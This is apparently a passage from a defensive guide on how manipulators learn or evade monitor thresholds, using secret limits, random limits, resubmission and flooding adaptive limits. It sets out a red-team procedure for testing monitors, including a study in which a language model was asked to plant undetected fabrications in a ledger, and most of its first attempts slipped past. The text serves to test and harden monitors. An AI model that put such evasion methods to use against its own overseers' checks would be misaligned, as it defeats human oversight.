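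A manipulator who can tell when an alarm goes off can soon work out a secret limit. Suppose the shop's monitor raises an alarm above 1,150 purchases, and the manipulator knows only that the limit is somewhere over 1,050. The manipulator brings the count to 1,060 on the first day and raises it by ten each day. The first alarm goes off on the eleventh day, at 1,160, so the manipulator now knows the limit to within ten purchases after triggering only one investigation. The shop can slow this down by not telling the people who supply the data which entries failed a check, though honest partners will then find it harder to correct their mistakes.

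A manipulator cannot discover the exact value of a limit that changes at random. If the shop draws a new limit between 1,100 and 1,200 every day, a manipulator who wants no risk of detection must stop at 1,100 and can add about 3,000 purchases a month. Going to 1,110 carries a 10% risk of detection each day, or 96% over 30 days. The random limit causes a false alarm on 0.42% of honest days. A fixed limit with the same false-alarm rate would be 1,132, and a manipulator who knew it could add about 3,950 purchases a month. In this example, the random limit cuts the fraud by roughly a quarter, a useful but modest gain.

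A random limit can also backfire if the manipulator can resubmit the same day's data after an alarm and face a new limit each time. A count of 1,150 has a 50% chance of passing on each attempt, and a 94% chance of passing at least once in four attempts. The shop should draw one limit per day, keep it even if someone resubmits the data, and store it where the people and systems that supply the data can't read it.

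Attackers can also exploit limits that adjust automatically. *Setting the threshold for high throughput detectors* (2017) describes a limit that becomes stricter about what counts as an anomaly as more data arrives, which keeps the number of alarms manageable. An attacker who floods the system with data can push this limit so far that the detector no longer reports the attack. A second detector with a fixed limit on data volume would detect the flood.

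The cautious approach is to choose limits as if the manipulator knew them. *Optimal Thresholds for Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Dynamical Environments* (2016) does this by assuming that the attacker can calculate the defender's thresholds and will choose the best response to them. The defender can still keep the limits secret, but any protection this adds is extra. It is better to randomise which records are audited, because a new sample is drawn every month and the manipulator cannot predict it from the previous one.

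### Testing a monitor against someone who adapts

A team can find out what its own monitors would miss by playing the manipulator. It should work on a copy of the pipeline, because false data in the live one could end up in reports, training data and the monitor's own baseline. The test could run like this:

1. Choose a number that determines a payment or reward, such as purchases per month.
2. Set the alarm limits using honest data, and measure the false-alarm rate on a later honest period.
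3. Write down what the manipulator can change and what the manipulator can see.
4. Have people who didn't build the monitor look for the largest falsification that passes, and let them see the alarms and try again.
5. Report the amount they added beside the false-alarm rate.

Setting the limits first stops the team from adjusting them to the attacks it has just seen. Bilal and colleagues propose the same for their comparison of metrics, traces and logs. The searchers should try deletions and delays as well as additions. One adaptive test in *HunterAgent*, for instance, silently dropped 10% of the records of programs starting, which cut the share of real attack steps that the agent found from 81.5% to 76.9%.

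For the shop, a report covering 30 days might look like the table below. The last column gives the chance that the fraud leads to an alarm or a failed audit. The audit rows assume that no genuine purchase fails an audit.

| Safeguard | What the manipulator sees | False alarms, share of honest days | False purchases added | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit of 1,150 | Limit and honest count | 0.13% | 4,500 | None |
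| Fixed limit of 1,150 | Limit only | 0.13% | 1,500 | 50% |
| Random limit, 1,100–1,200 | Range and honest count | 0.42% | 3,000 | None |
| Fixed limit and 300 audits that recognise every false record | Limit and honest count | 0.13% | 70 | 50% |
| Fixed limit and 300 audits that recognise 37% of false records | Limit and honest count | 0.13% | 190 | 50% |

Dai and colleagues tested their own ledger this way. They gave a language model the comparison rules and the ledger's contents, and asked it to add one undetected fabrication to each of 50 records. The rules caught all 15 fabrications with new wording but missed all 35 that repeated a genuine sentence from the same record, because they checked only whether the sentence had ever occurred. The researchers then changed one line so that each genuine sentence could account for only one entry. They told the model about the change and let it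 try again, and all 50 new attempts failed. However, the stricter rule wrongly flagged 2 of 21 genuine records from one harness, where the old rule had flagged none.

That is a better result than secrecy could give, because the attacker knew the rules and still failed. But it came from two rounds with one model, and a more capable or patient attacker might find another gap. Likewise, the amount a team reports is only the largest falsification its searchers found. The report should therefore also state how long they searched and what access they had, and the team should repeat the test whenever the pipeline or the monitor changes.
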